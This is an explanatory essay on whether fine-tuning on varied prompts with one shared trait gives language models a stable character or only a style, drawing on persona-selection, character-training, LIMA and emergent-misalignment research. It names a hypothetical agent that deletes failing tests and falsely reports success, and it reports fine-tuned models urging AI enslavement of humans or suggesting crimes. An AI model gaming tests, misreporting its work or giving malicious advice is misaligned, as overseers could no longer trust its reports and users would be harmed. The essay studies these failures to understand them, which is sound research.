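# Do varied prompts with uniform responses give a language model a stable disposition or a surface style?

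## The question and the terms it needs

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude learn to behave as assistants late in training, when developers show them how an assistant should respond. A common method pairs many different prompts with responses that all share one trait, such as honesty, caution, or cheerfulness. No training set can cover every situation the model will later encounter, so developers who use this method rely on the trait carrying over to new situations. Researchers disagree about how far it does, and about what the model has learned when it seems to.

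A very small training set for candour might have five user messages. Someone asks whether a custard recipe will work in a very hot oven. A programmer pastes in a bug fix and asks if it is right. A woman whose father has died asks whether an earlier scan would have saved him. A freelancer wants to deduct a family holiday from his taxes because he answered some emails on it. The last user asks the model to call their poem brilliant. All five responses are candid. The custard will curdle. The fix hides the error message but doesn't remove the bug. An earlier scan might have helped, though nobody can know that now. The freelancer can't deduct the holiday. The poem has one good image and a weak ending.

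Suppose the trained model is now used as a coding agent. This is an agentic setting, meaning that the model takes actions with tools over several steps instead of only replying. It edits a program and runs the tests, but four of them fail and it cannot find out why. Finally, it must write a short report for the person who assigned the work. Will the report mention the four failures?

None of the five examples involved a tool, a test or a mistake by the model. The developer presumably wants the same trait in both places. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, says the assistant should be forthright about its actions as well as its knowledge and confidence. But the trait may not carry over. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no training process can cover every case. It adds that a model can give the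 right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then go wrong in situations that differ from training.

### How training produces an assistant

The first and longest phase is pretraining, in which the model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. This produces a base model, which does little except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later phases, Lambert prompts a base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a series of calendar facts. A model with further training answers the same prompt in two sentences.

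Post-training covers everything that happens after that to shape how the model behaves as an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration response $y^*$, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t})$$

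Here $\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the $t$-th token of the demonstration, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities, and the formula has no term for candour. A model that has learned candour therefore gets the same loss as one that has learned a different regularity that produces the same words on the same prompts.

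In preference training, a person or another model compares two whole responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. For the poem, the pair might be the candid reply and a gushing one. In the classic version, developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt $x$ a score $r$. The scores are fitted so that the probability of the preferred response $y_w$ beating the rejected response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lambert points out that preference training teaches the model what to avoid as well as what to produce, which SFT on good examples does not.

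In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, or from a direct check, such as running the tests on a piece of code. In *Lecture 1* of a course based on the book, Lambert describes 2026 as the year of agentic training, in which models practise over many steps with tools. A developer who worries about failed test runs can now include them in training. This extends what training covers, but some situations will still fall outside it, and a model can still get a high score for the wrong reason.

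Some developers use a training procedure that pairs varied prompts with responses showing a single trait. Lambert's *Lecture 13* quotes Amanda Askell's account of how Anthropic trained character into its Claude models. The researchers write down a trait, the model generates many user queries relevant to it, and the model then writes responses and ranks them by how well they show the trait. Anthropic's aims included a form of candour. It wrote that developers can train models to be honest about whatever views they lean towards, even when the user disagrees.

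A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message, such as an instruction to be frank. Unlike training, it changes no parameters, and its effect may end when it is removed. Because a system prompt can make a model appear to have a trait without any training for it, finding out what training did requires testing the model without one. If every training example included the same system prompt, that prompt is also part of the context in which the model learned.

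A trait is any describable feature that many responses share, such as sycophancy or writing in Spanish. A persona is a pattern of traits that makes a model's responses look like those of one character. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas more loosely as "collections of correlated propensities". The correlation matters because, if candour usually occurs with other traits, training a model on candour might produce those traits too. The default persona is the character a model shows when no instruction assigns it another.

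### What "uniform" can mean

People who speak of uniform responses can mean at least three things, and the differences affect what a model could learn from them.

The simplest uniform responses are identical in wording. For example, a developer might answer a thousand dangerous requests with the same refusal sentence. Such data teach the model that sentence and perhaps a rule about when to produce it.

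The candour set is uniform in a looser way, since the responses share a trait but their content varies. A sentence from an answer about custard would not answer a question about tax, so the model has to learn something more abstract than wording to reproduce these responses. What it learns may still not be what the developer intended.

A single policy can also produce different responses to prompts that differ in relevant ways. In one Model Spec example, a user writing satire asks for made-up government statistics, and the assistant supplies them because readers of satire don't expect the truth. If the user wanted figures for a real briefing, the same policy of not misleading people would require the assistant to refuse to make them up. Someone who looked only at the outputs would see inconsistent behavior.

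It also matters whether responses are uniform in what they decide or in how they sound. In Lambert's example, a user asks several versions of one small model where to buy steroids. Each version had further training toward a personality, such as sarcastic, caring or poetic. Every version declines, but the manner changes completely. The reverse would be a model that always sounds frank but whose decisions vary.

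All five responses in the candour set contain bad news, so a model that learned to find something wrong with whatever the user brings would fit the data as well as a candid one. Bad news is a spurious feature here, meaning a feature that goes with the right answer in training but not in general. If a user submits a custard recipe that works, for example, a candid response needn't contain any bad news. Varying the topic doesn't fix this problem, although it does rule out some other mistakes, such as being frank only about food.

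Invariance theory is a branch of machine learning that studies which rules hold across different sources of data. In this theory, an environment is one of several data sources that share a rule but differ in other respects. Cooking questions and tax questions could count as two environments for candour, but they are not very helpful if users in both only ever bring things that are wrong.

The failed test run is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it differs from the training data in some respect. The term is not very informative unless that respect is specified. A question about pruning roses would be OOD only in topic. The test report differs from the training set because the model has tools, works over many steps and must describe its own conduct, and because an honest answer may look like failure at the task. A model could handle an unfamiliar topic and still be unable to handle any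 of these other differences.

### Four tests for a disposition

The word "disposition" comes from philosophy, where it means more than a record of past conduct. *Virtue Ethics* (2003), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts a virtue with a habit such as drinking tea. On this account, someone who deals honestly only for fear of getting caught lacks the virtue of honesty, because an honest person treats the fact that a statement would be a lie as a reason not to make it. The entry therefore calls it reckless to credit anyone with a virtue based on a series of similar actions, especially without knowing the reasons behind them. Both a fine-tuning set and a test set drawn from the same source are series of similar actions.

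*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a family of theories on which even having a belief consists in having a set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. For a language model, then, a disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across contexts, including contexts absent from training, for the relevant reasons. "Reasons" can mean the features of a situation that the behaviour depends on, which need not imply an inner life. For example, a model's verdict on a poem depends on the poem's quality if a better poem would have received a different verdict.

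A surface style, by contrast, is a regularity in wording, tone or format that need not affect what the model decides or does. Lambert gives the example of a blunt reply and a warm reply to a user panicking about a presentation. The replies sound like different people, but both advise practice and rest.

Four tests separate the two.

1. New contexts. The behaviour appears where training gave no example of it. Candour about roses is a weak pass, and candour about a failed test run is a much stronger one.
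2. Persistence. The behaviour holds under pressure and over time. The poet may argue, plead or come back forty messages later, and the verdict on the ending stays the same unless he has offered a reason to change it.
3. Action. The behaviour governs what the model does as well as how it words things. An agent with nothing but a frank tone could delete the four failing tests and then announce, very bluntly, that everything passes.
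4. Relevance. The behaviour responds to relevant differences and ignores irrelevant ones. The Model Spec asks that the facts in an answer not vary with the phrasing of the question, which covers irrelevant differences. The satirist's made-up statistics show the other half.

The relevance test is probably the hardest to apply, because somebody has to decide which differences matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the ability to see which features of a situation carry moral weight practical wisdom, and says moral rules cannot be applied reliably without it. The bereaved daughter and the programmer should both hear the truth, but the daughter's grief is a good reason to word it more carefully for her. A model that answered both in the same clipped tone would behave worse, even though its responses would be more uniform.

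Any of the tests can give a partial result. According to the encyclopedia entry, people who are honest on the whole still have blind spots. Similarly, a model may be candid in most new contexts and evasive in one.

These tests also require less than some philosophers would. Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that real character requires something like a body whose regulation gives the system a stake in what happens, continuity through time, and a model of itself that ties its history to lasting values. On that view, a model could pass all four tests and still only be complying very consistently. Yet for alignment, Zare asks for much the same evidence as these tests do, namely value-sensitive dispositions that stay stable under perturbation, distribution shift and changing incentives. This weaker notion of a stable disposition is enough for someone deciding whether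 to trust the agent's report.

### Stable and superficial at once

A trait can be both stable and superficial, as a verbal tic shows. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company traced much of this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. The reward tended to score responses higher if they mentioned creatures. Developers applied it only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that prompt.

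So the tic carried over to new contexts, at least in part. It remained far more common in its original setting, since Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained two thirds of its mentions of goblins. Some of the later spread was also not transfer in the strict sense, because OpenAI found creature words in the data for a later round of SFT, which trained the model on them directly.

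OpenAI's account does not address whether the goblins ever altered what a model did, but a tic can leave a model's actions unchanged. For example, a coding agent might call every bug a gremlin, in every language and on every project, and still edit exactly the lines it would have edited anyway. It would pass the test of new contexts and could well pass the test of persistence, but it would fail the test of action. Another agent might pass the test of action but fail the test of new contexts, because it reports failed test runs faithfully and never tampers with a test, yet flatters the poet.

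### Three views of what the model has learned

On the first view, training on a trait shifts the model's general character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose asking what sort of character would give the response in a training example to its prompt, and expecting the model to become more like that character. On the second view, post-training mostly teaches a style for presenting what the model already had from pretraining. On the third view, the model learns conditional behaviour, which it shows mainly when a prompt resembles its training contexts.

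The three views suggest different reports from the coding agent. A model with a candid character lists the four failures. One that has learned a style may write in a frank tone whether or not what it says is true, and one that is candid only in chat may stop being candid when it uses tools. Each view could be right about a different trait of the same model. For example, a model might be cautious everywhere, fond of goblins everywhere, and candid only in conversation.

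## The case that fine-tuning shifts a general character

A language model can write in many voices before any post-training. Predicting the next line of a novel or a forum argument is easier with some idea of who is speaking and what they want, so pretraining pushes a model to learn about characters. Marks and colleagues give the example of a base model continuing a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too. The model needs some grasp of David's motives to have him give her a lukewarm reference.

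In a chat, the model writes the lines of one particular character, the Assistant. On the view that training shifts a general character, every training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Pretraining leaves many possibilities open: the Assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each example makes the characters who would have given that response more probable and the others less probable. Marks and colleagues put this in words, but it has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

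$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(c)\,\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Here $c$ is a possible character, $P(c)$ is its probability after pretraining, and $D$ is the training set of prompts $x_i$ and responses $y_i$.

Suppose a candid adviser would give responses like the five candid ones about the custard, the bug fix, the scan, the taxes and the poem half the time. A fault-finder who dislikes everything would do so equally often, and a flatterer one time in twenty. Each example then cuts the odds of the flatterer relative to the adviser by a factor of ten, and all five together cut them by a factor of 100,000. The odds between the adviser and the fault-finder don't change. Another example, in which the recipe works and the response confirms it, would begin to separate those two. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any set of prompts. A new prompt is informative if the characters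 that are still plausible would answer it differently.

Five chat examples could affect a coding agent's report because a candid adviser would probably also admit that four tests had failed. The Center on Long-Term Risk traces such links between traits to pretraining data. In one of its examples, researchers made a model more honest in general by fine-tuning it on a limited set of honest responses. In another, a toy experiment by Fabien Roger, the "traits" were arbitrary passwords that an earlier round of training had linked. Fine-tuning the model to output some of the passwords brought back the others. Since the passwords had no psychological connection, it seems that traits only need to have been learned together for fine-tuning on some to bring out the others.

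The view also correctly predicts some odd results. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer questions unrelated to birds as though it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. A person who used those names would probably have lived when there were 38. For similar reasons, Marks and colleagues advise developers who want a model to keep its system prompt confidential to train it to decline to share the prompt rather than to deny knowing of one, because training it to make such denials would be evidence that the Assistant is a liar.

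This view predicts that the effects of fine-tuning will transfer broadly, but not that the model's character will be stable in every context. According to Marks and colleagues, who hold this view, training leaves a distribution over characters rather than a single fixed one, and the conversation keeps updating that distribution. A prompt that contains many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests can therefore make it comply with the next one. They also think that treating fine-tuning as literal Bayesian updating goes somewhat beyond the evidence, and they leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains.

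### Training a character on purpose

If this is right, developers should be able to train a character deliberately and have it become the model's default. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation of the kind of character training that companies use. They trained the models that gave the sarcastic, caring and poetic refusals to the steroid question. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, all small models already post-trained as assistants.

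The procedure begins with a constitution for each of 11 personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" and misaligned. Each constitution is a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The flourishing persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. The misaligned persona hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

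The next step is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher, a larger model, has the constitution in its system prompt and answers a range of prompts in character. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution. A form of preference training then makes the student more likely to give the teacher's response and less likely to give its own, so it has to learn to show the character without being instructed to. The prompts combine a general-purpose collection with new ones that the researchers designed to bring out each statement in the constitution, which makes this a clear case of varied prompts with a uniform trait.

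In the last stage, introspection, the student generates its own training text by answering each of ten reflective prompts 1,000 times and holding 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself in character. One prompt calls for a long Wikipedia-style biography of the student, and the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts is meant to teach the student details of the character that the constitution left out.

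To test how much of a model's character had changed, Maiya and colleagues offered it two traits at a time, from a list of about 150, and told it to pick one and adopt it without saying which. A second model judged which trait it had picked. Training raised the traits in the constitution and also lowered opposing traits that the constitution never mentioned. The three models' rankings of all the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. One would expect this if training changed a whole character. But all three models learned from the same teacher, so some of the agreement may come from the teacher's own habits.

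Two further tests measured how well the character withstood attempts to disrupt it. Both used a classifier, a small model that reads a response and predicts which of the 11 personas wrote it. In the first test, the researchers told the models to break character, for example by ignoring any role-play and responding in a way true to their real identity. Models that had the character only from a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity as it runs, preserved the character much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Training preserved it best on average across the models, and the full training procedure did better than distillation alone.

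In the second test, the original model, which had no character training, answered a user's prompt. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue the conversation. The bland first answer pulls the trained model back towards its old manner. The scores below come from this test only. F1 combines precision (the share of responses the classifier assigned to a persona that belonged to it) and recall (the share of that persona's responses that the classifier caught). A perfect score is 1.

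| F1 on the "Tell me more" test | Distillation only | Distillation and introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

These results are good evidence that the trait persists, at least over one extra turn, but weaker evidence that it affects what the model does, since a classifier can recognise sarcasm or rhyme from the wording alone.

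Maiya and colleagues gave three of the personas standard multiple-choice tests to check whether character training damages general ability. The results also provide some better evidence that the training affected content. The scoring compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so tone can't affect it. The misaligned Llama's score on a set of science questions fell from 59.2% to 41.9%, while its score on a commonsense test that depends less on factual recall fell only from 60.8% to 56.7%. The loving Llama's science score barely changed. Maiya and colleagues suspect that the misaligned model was following its constitution, which includes giving plausible but misleading information. If so, the trait carried over from conversation to choosing between fixed answers. The effect varied, though, and the misaligned Qwen lost less than a point on a broad test of academic knowledge.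 None of these tests gave the models tools, unlike a separate agentic email test of character-trained models.

### Narrow training and broad change

Some of the best evidence for the character view comes from fine-tuning that was not meant to give a model a character. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with insecure code and no comment or explanation. The resulting model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding prompts. Its behaviour also changed outside coding. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave illegal advice to users with harmless questions, and praised Nazi ideology. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. Broad bad behaviour that follows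 fine-tuning on bad behaviour in one narrow domain is called emergent misalignment.

Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. The most informative comparison kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example to teach a class about security. That model did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent during training matters, beyond the content of its messages.

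Persona selection explains this comparison well. Someone who slips a security hole into your program without telling you is probably malicious, or at least careless of your interests, while someone who writes one because you need it for a lesson is being helpful. The same code is therefore evidence for different characters. A model that had only learned a habit of writing bad code would have no obvious reason to become cruel in one case and stay polite in the other. Inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, relies on the same difference.

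Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a base model too, after putting their questions inside a coding task so that it would answer them. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on GPT-4o's earlier training as an assistant, which might have taught it a sharp contrast between good and bad assistants. The effect was stronger when a question's format resembled the training data. For instance, asking for answers as Python strings raised the rate of misaligned answers. This is consistent with persona selection, since context may change which character the model portrays, but it counts against the idea that training gives a model the same character everywhere. Later work on conditional misalignment examines this dependence on context directly.

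In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance and car maintenance, and with wrong answers in maths and science. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained only on wrong advice about cars. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, it began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect in a different model, even though a reward only scores the model's answers and supplies no text to imitate.

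Wang and colleagues then looked for a cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They trained it on pretraining data, guessing that the important features had formed by then. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, on average, in the misaligned models. They then artificially strengthened each one in the original model and kept the ten with the strongest effect on its behaviour.

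Wang and colleagues found that the feature with the most control over misalignment, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in pretraining text when a morally questionable character is speaking. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other top features respond to sarcasm, including one for long passages of deliberately terrible advice. They propose an explanation close to persona selection, in which the model learned about such characters in pretraining and portrays one because that is an easy way to fit a training set full of bad advice. On this account, the model also takes on the character's other behaviour.

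This is better evidence than behaviour alone, because the researchers intervened on the feature and the behaviour changed. But the "character" each model acquired may be a mixture of several tendencies that happen to increase together, rather than a single malicious character. Models trained on different bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and none of their patterns matched the effect of any one feature. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but didn't increase factual errors, which a sarcasm feature caused.

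The change was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of its misalignment on the main questions. A similar amount of good health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%, even though it came from a different domain. On a wider set of questions, some bad behaviour remained, and the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The general character therefore seems to have recovered faster than the habit of writing insecure code, which is some evidence that the two are different things. But a good character produced by training might be as easy to remove.

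All this evidence comes from fairly artificial data, in which another model wrote the bad responses. When Wang and colleagues trained on ordinary human-written data, they found broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

### How much of a trait carries over

The character view by itself doesn't predict how much a trait will transfer. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a pattern in the amount of transfer. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, from four families, to either give unsafe advice or be sycophantic. They trained each model on one topic, such as medicine, and then asked it questions on other topics, such as home repair. A judge model counted how many responses showed the trait.

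The researchers varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, so that some runs learned the trait weakly and others strongly. They then compared the rate of the trait on the training topic, $p_{\text{ID}}$, with the rate on a new topic, $p_{\text{OOD}}$. The two rates roughly obey this formula:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{ID}})$$

The probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The probit stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, where there is little room for further change, so that the relationship between the rates on the two topics becomes a straight line. The intercept $\alpha$ sets how common the trait is on the new topic when it appears in half the responses on the training topic. The slope $\beta$ sets how much the rate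 on the new topic changes with the rate on the training topic, with both measured on the probit scale.

Unsafe advice spread from medicine to home repair in a weaker form, with a slope between about 0.56 and 0.70, depending on the judge. With a slope of 0.6 and an illustrative intercept of −0.3, the right-hand side is −0.3 when half of a model's medical answers are unsafe, which converts back to 38% on home repair. If a stronger run makes 84% of the medical answers unsafe, the right-hand side is −0.3 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.3, or about 62%.

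Mukherjee and colleagues pooled the results from the five models and fitted a line for each of 14 pairs of training and test topics. Every line accounted for at least 90% of the variation ($R^2 \geq 0.9$), even though one of the models, Falcon Mamba, has a quite different architecture from the rest. Most of the usual training settings moved a model along its line without changing the slope much. Turning down the learning rate to stop a trait from spreading will therefore mostly make the model learn less of the trait.

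Predicting a model that was not used to fit the line is harder. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the prediction was worse than guessing the fifth model's own average. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, which is small enough for a rough forecast but too large to certify that a model is safe.

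Which layers are trained makes a bigger difference. These models process text through a stack of 28 to 64 layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three at a time. For unsafe advice, training the last three gave a shallower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of topics. They also compared runs that had learned the trait about equally well on the training topic. Across all these comparisons, the median difference on new topics was only about 2 percentage points, partly because many runs had learned very little. When both runs gave unsafe advice at least half the time on the training topic, training the last layers lowered the rate on new topics by a median of 28 points compared with training the first.

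The models were about as sycophantic on new topics as on the one they had trained on, whichever layers the training changed. Of the traits in these experiments, sycophancy may come closest to being independent of topic. Traits can therefore transfer to different degrees, even with the same models and the same method.

The results fit the character view only in part. One might expect different models to share a line if they had all learned similar characters from similar text. But earlier researchers had found the same kind of line in ordinary classification tasks, which involve no character, so the line is not special evidence for personas. The layer result fits the view less well. If training examples are evidence about a character, the same examples should support the same conclusion wherever in the network the learning happens. Yet two models trained on the same topic could give equally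 dangerous medical advice and differ widely on home repair, so something besides the evidence in the data affects how broadly a model generalizes from it.

The new topics were also fairly close to the old ones, since a user who asks about home repair instead of medicine is still asking for advice in a chat. And the main judge counted much advice that was merely careless as unsafe. It rated 25.4% of a large sample of responses unsafe, compared with only 4.3% under the stricter rubric from the research on emergent misalignment. Much of what spread may have been carelessness, with little of the open malice that Betley and colleagues reported.

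### What prompt variety contributes

The main objection to applying this evidence to varied prompts is that the most dramatic results came from narrow ones. The insecure-code model was trained on 6,000 different tasks, but all were requests for code, and the car-advice model was trained only on questions about cars. Both models changed far outside those domains, so the breadth of the change can't have come from the breadth of the prompts. It more likely came from what the models had already learned about the sort of person who gives bad advice.

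Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found more direct support for the role of prior knowledge. They recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and this activity partly predicted how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

None of the other experiments isolates variety either. Maiya and colleagues used varied prompts, but they mainly compared training with and without introspection, and did not train the same personas on a narrower set of prompts. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the number of examples but trained on only one topic at a time. A direct test would keep the trait and the number of responses fixed, widen only the range of prompts, and then measure behaviour in situations unlike any of the training prompts.

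On the character view, varied prompts may help by ruling out the wrong characters. For the fault-finder, that requires prompts that include good work, which more subjects alone would not supply. Similarly, when the researchers had the prompts request insecure code, they changed what the prompts implied about the assistant without adding a new topic, and the broad misalignment did not appear.

How much training a character needs probably also depends on how familiar it is to the model. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that personas usually come from pretraining data or from similarly heavy training on synthetic documents, and that introducing one robustly seems rather difficult. Candid people are common in human writing, so a model trained on candour has already seen many examples of it. It has seen far fewer examples of an AI that is comfortable with being switched off. For traits like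 that, Marks and colleagues suggest writing the missing examples, such as stories about AIs that behave well, and adding them to the text a model is trained on before post-training.

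## The case that post-training mostly teaches format and style

If a model has already learned from plenty of text by candid people in pretraining, post-training may have little left to teach it about candour. Perhaps the model only needs to learn how an assistant's answers usually look. On this view, fine-tuning on varied prompts with uniform responses teaches format and tone, while the substance of each answer comes from pretraining.

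The best-known form of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (their word for post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users, meaning which of the many ways of writing it already knows. They reasoned that a small set of examples should therefore be enough to make a good assistant, at a time when other developers were fine-tuning on millions.

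"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether post-training mostly teaches format and style by fine-tuning a base model, LLaMA 65B, on 1,000 examples with diverse prompts and responses in one style. It used no preference training or reinforcement learning. Of the examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves, and many of their responses acknowledged the question before answering it. To keep the style uniform, they dropped Stack Exchange answers that used the first person or mentioned other answers, and changed the usual opening of wikiHow articles from "This article" to "The following answer".

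Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. Newer models have long since surpassed all of these. The comparison with Alpaca is still informative because Zhou and colleagues trained their version of Alpaca from the same base model on 52,000 examples, and people tended to prefer LIMA.

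LIMA also handled requests whose format had no close match in its training data, such as writing stand-up comedy. Zhou and colleagues judged 45% of its responses to 20 such prompts excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% for 50 randomly chosen prompts. The uniform style seems to have carried over to new formats fairly well, although these samples are small.

The results on safety were more mixed. LIMA's training data included 13 toxic or malicious requests, each paired with a full or partial refusal and an explanation. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. It may have learned to decline requests that look harmful without learning much about what makes a request harmful, though ten prompts are too few to be sure.

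### Which words training changes

LIMA supports the hypothesis only indirectly, since a small training set could still change a model a great deal. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) looks for the changes directly by comparing models token by token before and after post-training.

They first had the post-trained model answer a question $q$, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position $t$, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and ranked every possible next token by the base model's probabilities. They then looked up the rank of the token that the post-trained model had actually chosen:

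$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ under } P_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q,\, o_{<t})$$

Here $o_t$ is the chosen token and $o_{<t}$ is everything before it in the answer. A rank of 1 means the base model also ranks that token first. Lin and colleagues counted a token as shifted if its rank was greater than 3.

When a post-trained version of Llama 2 answered 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tokens it produced were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. In an answer about dogs, for example, the matching tokens included "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words that structure an answer or make it polite, such as "Hello", "However" and "Remember", along with words used in refusals and warnings. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

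If post-training mostly teaches format and style, a good prompt might have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues wrote one with general instructions and three fixed examples of well-organised, friendly answers. In their tests, base models given this prompt matched or beat some post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, also gave base models rough hints about what a response should contain. The base models' responses were then as similar to post-trained models' responses as those were to each other. Lake and colleagues conclude that current post-training captures the useful part of what a base model can do as an assistant without extending it.

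These findings are good evidence of what a base model can say but weaker evidence of what it tends to do, which is what matters for a disposition. A hint about a response's content may determine the behavior being tested. For example, if someone tells a base model that a coding agent's report should cover four failed tests, the model may write a candid report, but this doesn't show that it would have mentioned the failures unprompted.

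The token count has a similar problem, because at each point Lin and colleagues gave the base model the post-trained model's response so far. Once a report begins "Unfortunately, four", even a model with no tendency to be honest will probably continue with something about failed tests. Post-training might have changed only the first word, and that word could have determined whether the report was honest. Lin and colleagues found that the two models' predictions differed most near the start of a response and converged as it went on.

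Counting tokens also treats every token as equally important. Changing "All tests pass" to "Four tests fail" reverses a report's conclusion, but changes only two words out of what may be hundreds. Lin and colleagues describe apologies and safety disclaimers as stylistic, but some of the shifted words, such as "cannot", can open a refusal, and refusing a request is a decision, whatever its tone. Changing 5% of tokens could therefore change the model's style or completely change its policy, depending on which tokens they are.

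### How much information training adds

Critics of the hypothesis have mostly attacked its claim about capabilities. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, made what is probably the main reply. If post-training only brings out what a model already knows, its performance on a task should level off after a few examples. They found instead that performance keeps rising as a power law in the number of examples $n$:

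$$\text{performance} \propto n^{b}$$

Under such a law, each doubling of the data raises performance by the same proportion. If the exponent $b$ were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would raise a score by about 7%, whether from 100 examples to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Lambert has objected to the hypothesis on similar grounds.

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the hypothesis, which doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with something closer to a measurement. They ask how short a computer program can be if it has access to the model and must reach a given score on a task:

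$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, and $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model's parameters $\theta$. The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of examples to fine-tune on, or a small set of changes to the parameters. We can compare all three by the program's length in bits. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

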